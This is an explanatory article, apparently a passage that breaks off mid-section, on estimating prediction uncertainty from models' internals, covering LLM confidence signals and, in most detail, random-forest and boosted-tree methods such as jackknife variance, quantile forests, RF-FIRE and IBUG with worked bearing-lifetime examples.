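# Estimating prediction uncertainty from a model's internal activations or structure

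## What does it mean to read uncertainty from inside a model?

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how much to trust a single prediction. Even a model that is right 95% of the time makes mistakes, and its wrong answers usually look just like its right ones. Uncertainty estimation methods therefore give each prediction a score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The score can be a probability, a distance or a count, for example. Many methods instead report a confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Some methods compute these scores from the model's output alone. Others use signals from inside the model, such as the path an input takes through a decision tree or the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

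*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) takes its examples from machine maintenance. One model reports a fault in the inner ring of a bearing with 90% confidence. Another predicts that a bearing will run for 120 more weeks, give or take 15, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. An engineer who reads "90%" may order the part. At 55%, she might send a technician to look (deferring to a person), take another vibration reading, or leave the case undecided (abstaining). Users of language models have similar choices. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) lists abstention, extra verification of doubtful answers, and retrieval, which means searching for documents that might settle the matter.

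### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, called splits. A tree that predicts faults in bearings might test whether the vibration is above 3 millimetres per second and, if so, whether the temperature is above 70 °C. The training algorithm chooses each split to make the outcomes within each resulting group as similar as possible, and it stops when another split would gain too little or leave too few examples in a group. Each end node, or leaf, holds the training examples that reached it, and the tree predicts their average outcome for any new input that reaches the same leaf. If 18 of the 20 bearings in a leaf had a fault, the tree predicts a 90% probability of a fault.

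A leaf where 1,800 of 2,000 bearings had a fault gives the same 90%, though most people would trust that figure more. The output doesn't show the difference, but anyone with the model can look inside the tree to see how many examples the leaf holds and how much their outcomes vary.

Single decision trees are unstable because changing a few training examples can produce quite different splits. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees, often several hundred. The algorithm grows each tree independently on a random resample of the training data, and usually allows only a random subset of the features at each split. Because the trees are trained separately to predict the same thing, the spread of their predictions is a possible uncertainty score.

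Boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. The model after *m* trees is F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x), where h_m is the new tree and η, the learning rate, is a small number that limits each correction. Suppose a bearing lasted 120 weeks and the model starts from the average over all bearings, 100 weeks, so the error is 20 weeks. If the first tree predicts that error exactly and η is 0.1, the model's prediction rises to 102 weeks, and the next tree is fitted to the remaining 18. Because the trees predict leftover errors rather than lifetimes, the spread of their predictions can't be interpreted as simply as it can in a forest.

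### Layers, logits and tokens

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting vector of activations is that layer's hidden state. The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

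softmax(z)_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If a network's logits are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Logits of −3 and −5 give the same probability because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. It discards the logits' overall size, which might have indicated that neither class fits.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) illustrates the danger with a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features probably fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so the network puts most of the probability on cat rather than splitting it evenly, as one might hope. A high softmax value therefore means only that the input fits one class better than the others, and the input may not resemble anything in the training data.

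Language models repeat this computation many times over. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes logits for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax turns them into probabilities, the system picks one token, and the extended text becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

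p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, whether or not they are worse, because their probabilities are products of more factors. Every token also has a hidden state at every layer. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens computes 3,200 of these vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long, and discards nearly all of them once the answer is finished. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of a frozen model, in this case to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

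### The alternatives to looking inside

The alternative that requires the least computation is to use the model's output distribution. A user can take the largest softmax probability as the confidence, or compute the entropy, H = −Σ p_j ln p_j, as the uncertainty. The entropy is 0.37 for the cat-and-dog output of 0.88 and 0.12, compared with the two-class maximum of 0.69 for an even split. Both measures use only the output of the run that produces the prediction.

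They are also a stronger baseline than the bird example suggests. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive with far more elaborate methods at deciding which predictions to reject, but several methods, including an ensemble of networks, clearly beat it at spotting images unlike anything in the training set. So the weakness that Gawlikowski and colleagues described is real, but it matters most for unfamiliar inputs.

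An even simpler option for a language model is to ask it how confident it is. The model writes its confidence as a number or phrase along with its answer, so the user needs only the text. Researchers long rated this signal poorly because models overstated their confidence and clustered on round numbers, but recent results are more mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) studied language models that grade other texts, using a prompt that warns against overconfidence and has the model argue both sides first. On subjective questions, stated confidence held up better than scores from token probabilities for the GPT-5 generation of OpenAI's models, but not for older GPT models. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, are a harder case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's stated confidence did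 not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

Sampling-based methods run the model several times on the same input and treat disagreement among the answers as uncertainty. But "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore computed entropy over meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Another language model groups the sampled answers that imply one another, and the entropy is computed over these groups. Five differently worded answers that all mean Paris have an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61 over strings and 0 over meanings. If three mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy over meanings is 0.67. Counting the answers in each group requires only their text, though some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities.

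Ensembles apply the same idea to models instead of answers. A team trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their predictions. Dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of activations on each pass, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs, and the spread of those outputs replaces the disagreement between ensemble members. A random forest is already an ensemble, so comparing its trees' predictions requires no extra training.

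The methods differ considerably in how much access to the model they need and how many times they run it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common labels for access: black-box for text alone, grey-box for limited extras such as token probabilities, and white-box for the model's internals.

| Signal | Access needed | Model runs per prediction |
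|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, entropy | Class or token probabilities | One |
| Stated confidence | Text | One |
| Sampled answers, semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities in some versions | One per sample |
| Ensemble | Several trained models | One per member |
| Dropout at prediction time | The network itself | Several |
| Leaves and splits | The trees | One |
| Hidden states | The network's activations | About one |

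The choice of uncertainty method often depends on access to the model rather than on which method works best. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot read its hidden states, and token probabilities are getting harder to obtain too. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the change was intended. Internal signals are therefore available mainly to the companies that build the models and to people who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

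White-box access does not guarantee a better uncertainty score. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators on four tasks, using three small open-weight models from the generation of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which is now old. No estimator was reliable in every setting. On average, the probability of the answer from a single run did about as well as the best methods that used the model's attention weights or compared several samples.

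### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). As an example of aleatoric uncertainty, Nemani and colleagues describe a vibration sensor whose readings fluctuate. Collecting more readings does not remove the fluctuation. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for example, a fault detector was trained on only a handful of bearings of a new type, and more examples of that type would reduce it.

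For an ensemble, a standard formula splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions represents the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures how much the members disagree, represents the epistemic part. Suppose two networks both give a fault a probability of 50%. The total is 0.69, all of it aleatoric because the predictions are identical. If one network instead gives 100% and the other 0%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic because each individual prediction has zero entropy. The averaged output alone is therefore not enough to tell these cases apart. A single language model has no other members to compare with, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, the formula counts all its uncertainty as aleatoric, even the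 part that comes from a lack of knowledge.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful because the remedies differ. An ambiguous question calls for asking the user what they meant, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or for handing the question over. It is unclear whether the two can be measured separately. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. A learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one predicting 0% and the other 100%, has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between the models, and close to none if it means the number of models that remain possible. They also cite 2024 experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so in practice the second estimate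 adds little information to the first. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, find that when a model is systematically wrong, common methods overestimate the aleatoric part and underestimate the epistemic one.

Most of the signals in the table are best read as mixtures of noise and ignorance. This does little harm when predicting errors, since both produce them. It matters when a system uses the score to choose between asking the user and searching for a document.

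### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It can rank predictions well, giving correct ones higher scores than wrong ones, or it can be calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, five have the higher score on the correct answer. The exception is the pair with 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.7 for the wrong one. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5,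 and a perfect ranking would reach 1.

If every score is halved, the correct answers have scores of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2 and the wrong ones have 0.35 and 0.15. The same five pairs are in order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but calibration is worse. The original scores averaged 0.62, close to the 60% of answers that were right, while the halved scores average 0.31. (Five answers are far too few to establish calibration, and a matching average is only part of it.) A model can also be perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of only 0.5. This happens if it is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every answer, which makes its scores useless for choosing which answers to check.

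In theory, rescaling scores without changing their order does not change AUROC, but rounding can make rescaling matter in practice. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that most of the token-probability scores in its tests were above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals turned many of them into ties. Rescaling before rounding kept those scores distinct.

Whether a user needs good ranking or calibration depends on the decision. A good ranking is enough to send the most doubtful tenth of cases to a person. But suppose a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a check. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, and this rule works only if answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Many internal signals, such as the number of examples in a tree's leaf or the distance between hidden states, are not probabilities. They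 can rank cases as they are, but their calibration can be assessed only after someone uses examples with known answers to fit a function that maps them to probabilities.

Stated confidence is already on a probability scale, but it is often too high or too low. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 language models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models from June 2026 were overconfident on this task, the worst by 29 percentage points, while the leading July models were nearly calibrated.

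*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) shows that a model's stated probabilities can rank problems usefully even when they are far too high. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). The ranking would have helped a mathematician with a limited computing budget decide which problems to try first, but not predict how many would be solved.

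## How does a random forest show where its predictions are uncertain?

A regression forest predicts a number, such as how long a bearing will last, and its user normally sees only the average of the trees' predictions. Researchers have built uncertainty scores from how far the trees' predictions differ, how much the training outcomes vary within each leaf, and which training examples the leaves hold.

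### Disagreement between trees and noise within leaves

A random forest's default uncertainty score is the standard deviation of its trees' predictions. When the trees agree closely, the prediction depends little on which training examples each tree's random resample included.

Another score is the variance of the training targets, or known outcomes, within a leaf. It measures how much outcomes differ among training examples that the tree did not separate.

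Suppose a forest of three trees predicts a bearing's life in weeks, and a new bearing reaches leaves holding the targets {10, 12}, {11, 13} and {18, 20}. The leaf means are 11, 12 and 19, so the forest predicts 14. Both targets in each leaf lie one week from that leaf's mean, so each leaf has a variance of 1. The leaf means lie 3, 2 and 5 weeks from 14, so their variance is (9 + 4 + 25)/3 = 12.67. An engineer who looked only at the variance within leaves would think the prediction accurate to about a week, and would miss that one tree's prediction differs from the other two by at least seven weeks.

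Tree spread can fail in the opposite way, by missing variation within the leaves. If the leaves held {4, 24}, {5, 23} and {6, 22}, all three trees would predict 14 and their spread would be zero, while the mean leaf variance would be 81.67.

The law of total variance adds the two parts:

σ²(x) = (1/B) Σ_b σ_b² + (1/B) Σ_b (μ_b − μ)²

Here B is the number of trees, μ_b and σ_b² are the mean and variance of the targets in the leaf that tree b reaches, and μ is the forest's prediction. The total variance is 1 + 12.67 = 13.67 for the first bearing and 81.67 for the second, which gives standard deviations of 3.7 and 9.0 weeks. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) introduced this method for forests that predict how long a program will take to solve a problem. Two or three targets in a small leaf can be nearly equal by chance, so the method raises any leaf variance below 0.01 to 0.01.

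Leaf variance and the spread between trees both depend on how the trees were grown, so they don't cleanly separate aleatoric uncertainty (leaf variance) from epistemic uncertainty (tree spread). If a tree stops splitting early, its leaves mix dissimilar bearings, and the leaf variance includes differences that more splits could have explained. If it keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single example, the leaf variance is zero however noisy the data are, and much of the noise appears in the spread between trees instead.

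For a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the total variance adds nothing to the forest's output because it always equals p(1 − p), where p is the forest's average probability. A forest that gives a fault a probability of 70% has a total variance of 0.21, whether its leaves are mixed or its trees disagree. Only the split between variance within leaves and variance between trees adds information, and it adds none if every leaf holds a single class, because all the variance is then between trees. These scores are more useful for regression forests because a predicted number doesn't indicate its spread.

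### High-variance leaves

Leaf variance is an appealing uncertainty score because it identifies regions where similar inputs have different outcomes. These regions particularly interest chemists, since two molecules with almost the same structure can have very different effects on a protein. *Evaluating High-Variance Leaves as Uncertainty Measure for Random Forest Regression* (Dutschmann and Baumann, 2021) tested whether a score based on leaf variance could beat the default score, the spread of the trees' predictions. A leaf counted as high-variance if the standard deviation of its targets was more than half that of the whole dataset. The uncertainty score was the fraction of trees that predicted from such leaves.

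The experiments used 32 chemistry datasets of 137 to 4,662 molecules. In 29 of them, the forest predicted how strongly a molecule acts on a biological target. The other three covered toxicity, solubility and the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water. Each dataset was used twice, once with each molecule described by 200 physical and structural properties and once with a 2,048-bit fingerprint recording which groups of atoms it contains, which made 64 comparisons. Every forest had 500 trees with at least two examples per leaf, and each test prediction came from a forest trained without that molecule.

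For each score, Dutschmann and Baumann removed predictions one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, until half were left, and recalculated the mean squared error of the rest after each removal. They then measured the area between the resulting error curve and the curve of an ideal score that always removes the worst remaining prediction, so a smaller area is better. The area for high-variance leaves averaged 114.9% of the area for tree spread with the property descriptions, and 108.7% with the fingerprints.

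The ratio varied considerably around these averages. With fingerprints, it ranged from 80.1% on the dataset that suited high-variance leaves best to 129.0% on the one that suited them worst. Dutschmann and Baumann note that a smaller study could have reached the opposite conclusion, for instance by using only fingerprints and the three datasets that did not concern biological targets. With either score, removing the most uncertain half of the predictions reduced the error in every comparison. Removing only the most uncertain 5% sometimes increased the error, but only with high-variance leaves.

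They attribute the result to the problem in the three-tree example. Leaves can each be homogeneous and still give different predictions, and a count of noisy leaves doesn't measure that difference. But tree spread often detects noise indirectly, because noisy targets shift the leaf means from tree to tree. The two scores were positively correlated on every dataset, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.86.

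The comparison may understate how well leaf variance can estimate uncertainty. Dutschmann and Baumann chose the threshold from preliminary experiments without tuning it, and they say that tuning would change the results. They also suggest replacing the threshold with the average leaf variance, and combining the two scores where they are weakly correlated. They did not test the law of total variance, which does both.

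### Jackknife estimates

A random forest averages its trees' predictions, so its prediction is much more stable than any individual tree's. The spread among the trees therefore doesn't measure how much the forest's prediction would change with a different training set. Jackknife methods estimate that change by leaving out one training example at a time and adding up the squared changes in the forest's prediction.

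Retraining the forest once per example would be very slow, but it is unnecessary. A resample omits any given training example about 37% of the time, so the trees grown without example i already form a smaller forest that never used it. If f(x) is the full forest's prediction, f₋ᵢ(x) is the average over the trees grown without example i, and n is the number of training examples, the jackknife variance is

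V(x) = ((n − 1)/n) Σ_i (f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x))²

Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, studied this formula and a variant, the infinitesimal jackknife. For each training example, the variant computes the covariance, across trees, between the number of copies of that example in a tree's resample and the tree's prediction. It then adds up the squares of these covariances. If trees trained on three copies of one bearing predict much longer lives than trees trained on none, that bearing contributes a lot to the variance.

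Both formulas overestimate the variance when the forest has too few trees. Averages over different sets of trees differ by chance, and the jackknife adds up n of these differences, where n is the number of training examples. In one test with 500 trees, the estimate was about double the correct value. Wager and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the chance part. This correction reduces the growth in the number of trees needed from n^1.5 to n, so a training set 100 times larger needs 100 times as many trees instead of about 1,000 times as many. The ordinary jackknife needs 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife to reach the same accuracy.

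They also trained a forest on 314 cars to predict fuel consumption and tested it on 78 others. The error bars were generally wider where the predictions were worse. One exception was the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a pickup truck. The forest predicted its 32 miles per gallon almost exactly, but with a large standard error of 2. Wager and colleagues suggest that the forest did not consistently group it with either cars or trucks. A single correct prediction is not evidence against a high uncertainty score, since an uncertain prediction can still be correct.

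A low jackknife variance does not mean that a prediction is likely to be right. Wager and colleagues trained random forests to filter spam, letting them choose from 5, 19 or all 57 features at each split. The forest that chose from five made stable predictions, with standard errors below 0.1 on almost all emails. Some of those emails still had a predicted spam probability near 0.5, so the forest could not reliably classify them, and more training data would probably not have changed that.

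In regression, the same limitation makes jackknife error bars too narrow to serve as prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. *Random Forest Prediction Intervals* (Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the jackknife gives a confidence interval for the forest's average prediction, whereas an individual outcome also includes noise. Citrine, which sells software for designing materials, says in *Citrine Informatics* (2026) that it adds an explicit bias term to the jackknife variance to improve calibration.

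One way to check calibration is to divide each error by its predicted standard deviation. The results should have a standard deviation of 1. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied this check to 60 random forest configurations that estimated plant biomass from laser measurements taken in orbit. Increasing the number and depth of the model's trees improved both accuracy and calibration. But even the best configuration, with 1,000 trees up to 20 splits deep, had a standard deviation of 1.65 on this check, meaning its errors were about 65% larger than its uncertainty estimates implied.

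In *mlr3mbo*, Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared tree spread, the jackknife and total variance in software that searches for good settings of a machine-learning model when each trial takes a lot of computation. The software fits a forest to the trials so far and uses the forest's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next one. On their scale, random search scores 0 with the same number of trials and 1 with a million. While they were tuning the software on 14 tasks, switching from tree spread to total variance raised the score from 0.69 to 0.78. In the final configuration, going back to tree spread lowered the score by 0.05 and using the jackknife lowered it by 0.08, compared with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the score. Total variance therefore seems the best default of the three for this purpose, though the choice mattered less than having enough trees, since cutting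 the forest from 500 trees to 10 lowered the score by 0.15. The task rewards finding promising settings to try, which is not quite the same as detecting errors.

### Keeping every target

A variance cannot show whether outcomes are spread evenly or fall into separate groups. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, proposed keeping every target in every leaf instead of only the average. The trees grow as usual. For a new input x, a training example that shares a leaf with it receives a weight of one divided by the number of examples in that leaf, and a weight of zero if it is in a different leaf. Averaging over the trees gives each training example a final weight w_i(x), and the weights sum to one. The ordinary forest prediction is the weighted average of the targets. The quantile forest uses the same weights to estimate the probability that the outcome is at most y:

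F(y | x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · 1{y_i ≤ y}

The term 1{y_i ≤ y} is 1 if the target y_i is at most y and 0 otherwise. A 95% prediction interval runs from the value where F reaches 0.025 to where it reaches 0.975.

In the bearing example, the six targets 10, 11, 12, 13, 18 and 20 each have a weight of 1/6. Their variance is 13.67, the same as the total variance calculated earlier. The full list also shows that two thirds of the weight lies between 10 and 13 weeks and the rest at 18 and 20, so the forest's prediction of 14 falls in the gap between the two groups. An engineer deciding when to replace the bearing would probably rather know about the two groups than about the average.

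Meinshausen tested the method on five small datasets, the largest with 506 examples. The 95% intervals contained 90.2% to 98.6% of the outcomes, and their widths varied greatly within a dataset. Ozone levels, for example, were up to five times more predictable on some days than on others.

The flexibility has a cost, because each interval depends on the relatively few training examples near the input. Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler interval based on out-of-bag errors. The out-of-bag error of a training example is its target minus the average prediction of the trees that were grown without it, so it resembles an error on new data. (Conformal prediction also builds intervals from errors on held-out examples.) Their interval adds two quantiles of all these errors to the forest's prediction:

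[ŷ + D_{α/2}, ŷ + D_{1−α/2}]

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so D_{α/2} is the value that 5% of the errors fall below, and it is usually negative. On 60 datasets with a target of 90%, these intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes on average. Quantile forest intervals contained well over or well under 90% of outcomes on many datasets, and they tended to be as wide or wider.

However, the out-of-bag interval has the same width for every input, so it estimates the forest's typical error well but cannot rank predictions by uncertainty. It is also too narrow where the noise is unusually large. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues examined a point where the error variance was more than twice the average and the forest's prediction was biased. The out-of-bag intervals there contained the outcome far less often than intended. Quantile forests, whose intervals can widen where the noise is larger,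 generally did better in simulations with uneven noise.

### Proximities and the errors of neighbours

Out-of-bag errors from the training examples most like an input can be used to give that input its own interval. The forest can identify these examples because examples that often share a leaf are similar in the features that matter for the prediction. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two examples as the proportion of trees in which they share a leaf.

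Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, identified a flaw in Breiman's definition of proximity. Classification trees usually keep splitting until each leaf holds one class, so two training examples of different classes cannot share a leaf in a tree grown on both. Breiman's proximity therefore makes the classes look better separated than they would be for new data. The version in R's randomForest package counts only trees grown on neither example, but predictions reconstructed from these proximities still do not match the forest's own.

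Their replacement, RF-GAP, treats the two examples differently. To measure the proximity of example j to example i, it uses only the trees grown without i and asks how much j contributes to their predictions for i:

p(i, j) = (1/|S_i|) Σ_{t ∈ S_i} c_j(t) · I_t(i, j) / |M_i(t)|

S_i is the set of trees grown without i, or the whole forest if i is a new input. I_t(i, j) is 1 if i and j reach the same leaf of tree t and 0 otherwise. c_j(t) is the number of copies of j in that tree's resample, and |M_i(t)| is the number of training examples in the leaf i reaches, counting copies. Sharing a small leaf counts for more than sharing a large one. For example, if i reaches a leaf that holds four examples and two are copies of j, that tree contributes 0.5.

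The RF-GAP proximities to any one example sum to one, and Rhodes and colleagues proved that the average of the targets, weighted by these proximities, exactly equals the forest's out-of-bag prediction. For classification, the weighted vote also matches the out-of-bag prediction. The proximities therefore show how much each example contributed to the prediction. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) extends the construction to forests for time series. This equality relies on averaging the trees' predictions, so it does not apply directly to boosted trees.

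Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, used these neighbours to make out-of-bag intervals local. Their regression method, RF-FIRE, finds the k training examples with the highest RF-GAP proximity to the new input, collects their out-of-bag errors, and adds the lower and upper quantiles of those errors to the prediction:

[ŷ + D^(k)_{α/2}, ŷ + D^(k)_{1−α/2}]

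The paper's formula subtracts the lower quantile, but its text describes adding both the lower and upper quantiles. Subtracting a negative lower quantile would put the whole interval above the prediction.

Suppose the forest predicts that a bearing will last 120 weeks, and the middle 90% of its neighbours' errors run from −10 to +25 weeks. The 90% interval is then 110 to 145 weeks. For another bearing with the same prediction but neighbours' errors from −3 to +4 weeks, the interval is 117 to 124 weeks. The method can also correct a consistent local mistake, which tree spread and leaf variance cannot do. If almost all the neighbours lasted 5 to 15 weeks longer than predicted, the interval is 125 to 135 weeks, which excludes the original prediction.

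The number of neighbours, k, controls how local the interval is. When k equals the size of the training set, RF-FIRE reduces to the constant-width interval of Zhang and colleagues. A small k gives narrower intervals that respond more to the input, but the outcome falls outside them too often, partly because estimating extreme quantiles takes a reasonable number of errors. A 95% interval leaves five errors beyond each end with 200 neighbours, but only half an error with 20. Rhodes and colleagues found that about 200 neighbours, or 3–5% of a dataset, were generally enough to reach the intended coverage. By default, they use every training example with a non-zero proximity.

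They compared three methods on 35 regression datasets at five coverage levels from 70% to 99%, using a score of their own that rewards narrow intervals and penalises missing the intended coverage:

score = 1 / (width × (1 + |coverage − target|))

| Method | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| RF-FIRE | 1.971 |
| Out-of-bag intervals | 1.847 |
| Quantile regression forests | 1.759 |

RF-FIRE's lead is hard to interpret because the penalty for missing the target coverage is weak. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval that contains only 85% of outcomes is 27% narrower than a correct one, and its score is about 24% higher. RF-FIRE beat the out-of-bag intervals by only 7%. A method could get the same lead by making its intervals too narrow, though RF-FIRE may well give better intervals.

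For classification, Rhodes and colleagues proposed RF-ICE, which gives each prediction a trust score. One version is the proximity-weighted share of neighbours that the forest classifies correctly out of bag:

T_i = Σ_j p(i, j) · 1{out-of-bag prediction for j is correct}

If three neighbours have proximities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the forest is wrong only about the last one, the trust score is 0.8. The other version, RF-ICE Conformity, compares the k highest proximities to examples of one class with the k highest to examples of all the other classes. A prediction scores well if its nearest neighbours in the predicted class are much closer than those in any other class.

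Each method was tested on 72 classification datasets by rejecting its least trusted predictions step by step, measuring the accuracy of the rest, and averaging the area under the resulting curve over ten random seeds. RF-ICE Conformity scored 0.965, but an older conformity measure from 2010 scored 0.964. The weighted share of correct neighbours scored 0.932, hardly better than the difference between the two highest class probabilities, which scored 0.929 and requires only the forest's output. These gaps are tiny compared with the reported variation of about 0.07 to 0.12. Comparing neighbours by class seems to improve on the output probabilities by about 0.035, but most of that gain was already available before RF-GAP.

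### Inputs outside the training data

All of these methods can fail on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with ten features and made predictions at a point where every feature was three standard deviations from its mean. In the scenarios where two features interacted, out-of-bag intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained almost none, and quantile forest intervals also contained far fewer than 90%. They do not recommend any of the intervals they studied for regions without training data.

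A random forest's uncertainty scores can miss inputs far outside the training range, because each split on a feature lies between two values in the training data. If the hottest bearing in the training data ran at 90 °C, a bearing at 300 °C gets the same result as one at 90 °C at every temperature split. If their other features are equal, the two bearings reach the same leaf in every tree and so have the same tree spread, leaf variance, jackknife variance and neighbours.

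Gaps within the training range are easier to handle. Trees usually split halfway between two neighbouring training values, but *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* uses a random point between them. If the training data has bearings at 60 °C and 90 °C but none in between, a halfway split is always at 75 °C, and every tree that splits there puts a bearing at 70 °C with the cooler group. With random splits, about a third of those trees put it with the hotter group, so their predictions differ and the uncertainty score rises. The disagreement is greatest at 75 °C, the middle of the gap. Random splits make no difference at 300 °C, because no split can lie above 90 °C.

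## How can boosted trees report uncertainty when their trees depend on one another?

Each boosted tree predicts the error left by earlier trees instead of the target, so disagreement among the trees is a poor uncertainty score. For the bearing that lasted 120 weeks when the average was 100, trees that predict the leftover error exactly output 20, 18, 16.2, and so on towards zero. These outputs differ a lot even though the final prediction is right. For a bearing that lasted 100 weeks, every tree outputs zero. The spread of the trees' outputs therefore mostly shows how far a prediction is from the average.

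The jackknife's shortcut of reusing trees grown without a given training example doesn't work either, because removing an example from the first boosted tree changes the errors that all later trees have to fit. In *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) call uncertainty estimation for boosting under-explored and change the training itself. They combine a form of regularisation called Boulevard with either dropout or trees grown in parallel. A central limit theorem, the usual basis for confidence intervals, then holds for the boosted model.

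Other methods leave the trees as they are and look for a different signal in them.

### IBUG

Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, proposed IBUG, which works with any boosted regression model after training. It ignores what the trees output and uses only which training examples share leaves with the new input. The affinity of training example x_i to a new input x is the number of trees in which they reach the same leaf:

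A(x_i, x) = Σ_t 1{R_t(x_i) = R_t(x)}

R_t(x) is the leaf that x reaches in tree t. IBUG takes the k training examples with the highest affinity for x and computes the variance of their targets. It then predicts a distribution, usually normal, with this variance and a mean equal to the boosted model's prediction.

Suppose a model has four trees, and five training bearings have affinities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 to a new one. These five bearings lasted 20, 24, 28, 40 and 5 weeks, respectively. With k = 3, IBUG uses the three bearings with the highest affinities, which lasted 20, 24 and 28 weeks. Their mean is 24 and their variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3 = 10.67, which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 weeks. If the boosted model predicts 26 weeks, IBUG outputs a normal distribution with a mean of 26 weeks and that standard deviation. With k = 4, IBUG would also include the bearing that lasted 40 weeks,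 and the variance would rise to 56. Because the variance depends on k, IBUG chooses k using validation data.

The variance measures the neighbours' spread around their own mean of 24 weeks, and the model's prediction sets only the centre of the distribution. If the model predicted 50 weeks, the variance would still be 10.67, although no neighbour lasted longer than 28. RF-FIRE could detect such a local mistake because it uses the neighbours' out-of-bag errors.

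Neighbours' targets can also differ for reasons the model understands. The three bearings might have lasted 20, 24 and 28 weeks because they ran at different temperatures, and the model might predict all three correctly. In that case 10.67 is much too large. IBUG therefore rescales the variance:

σ² ← γσ² + δ

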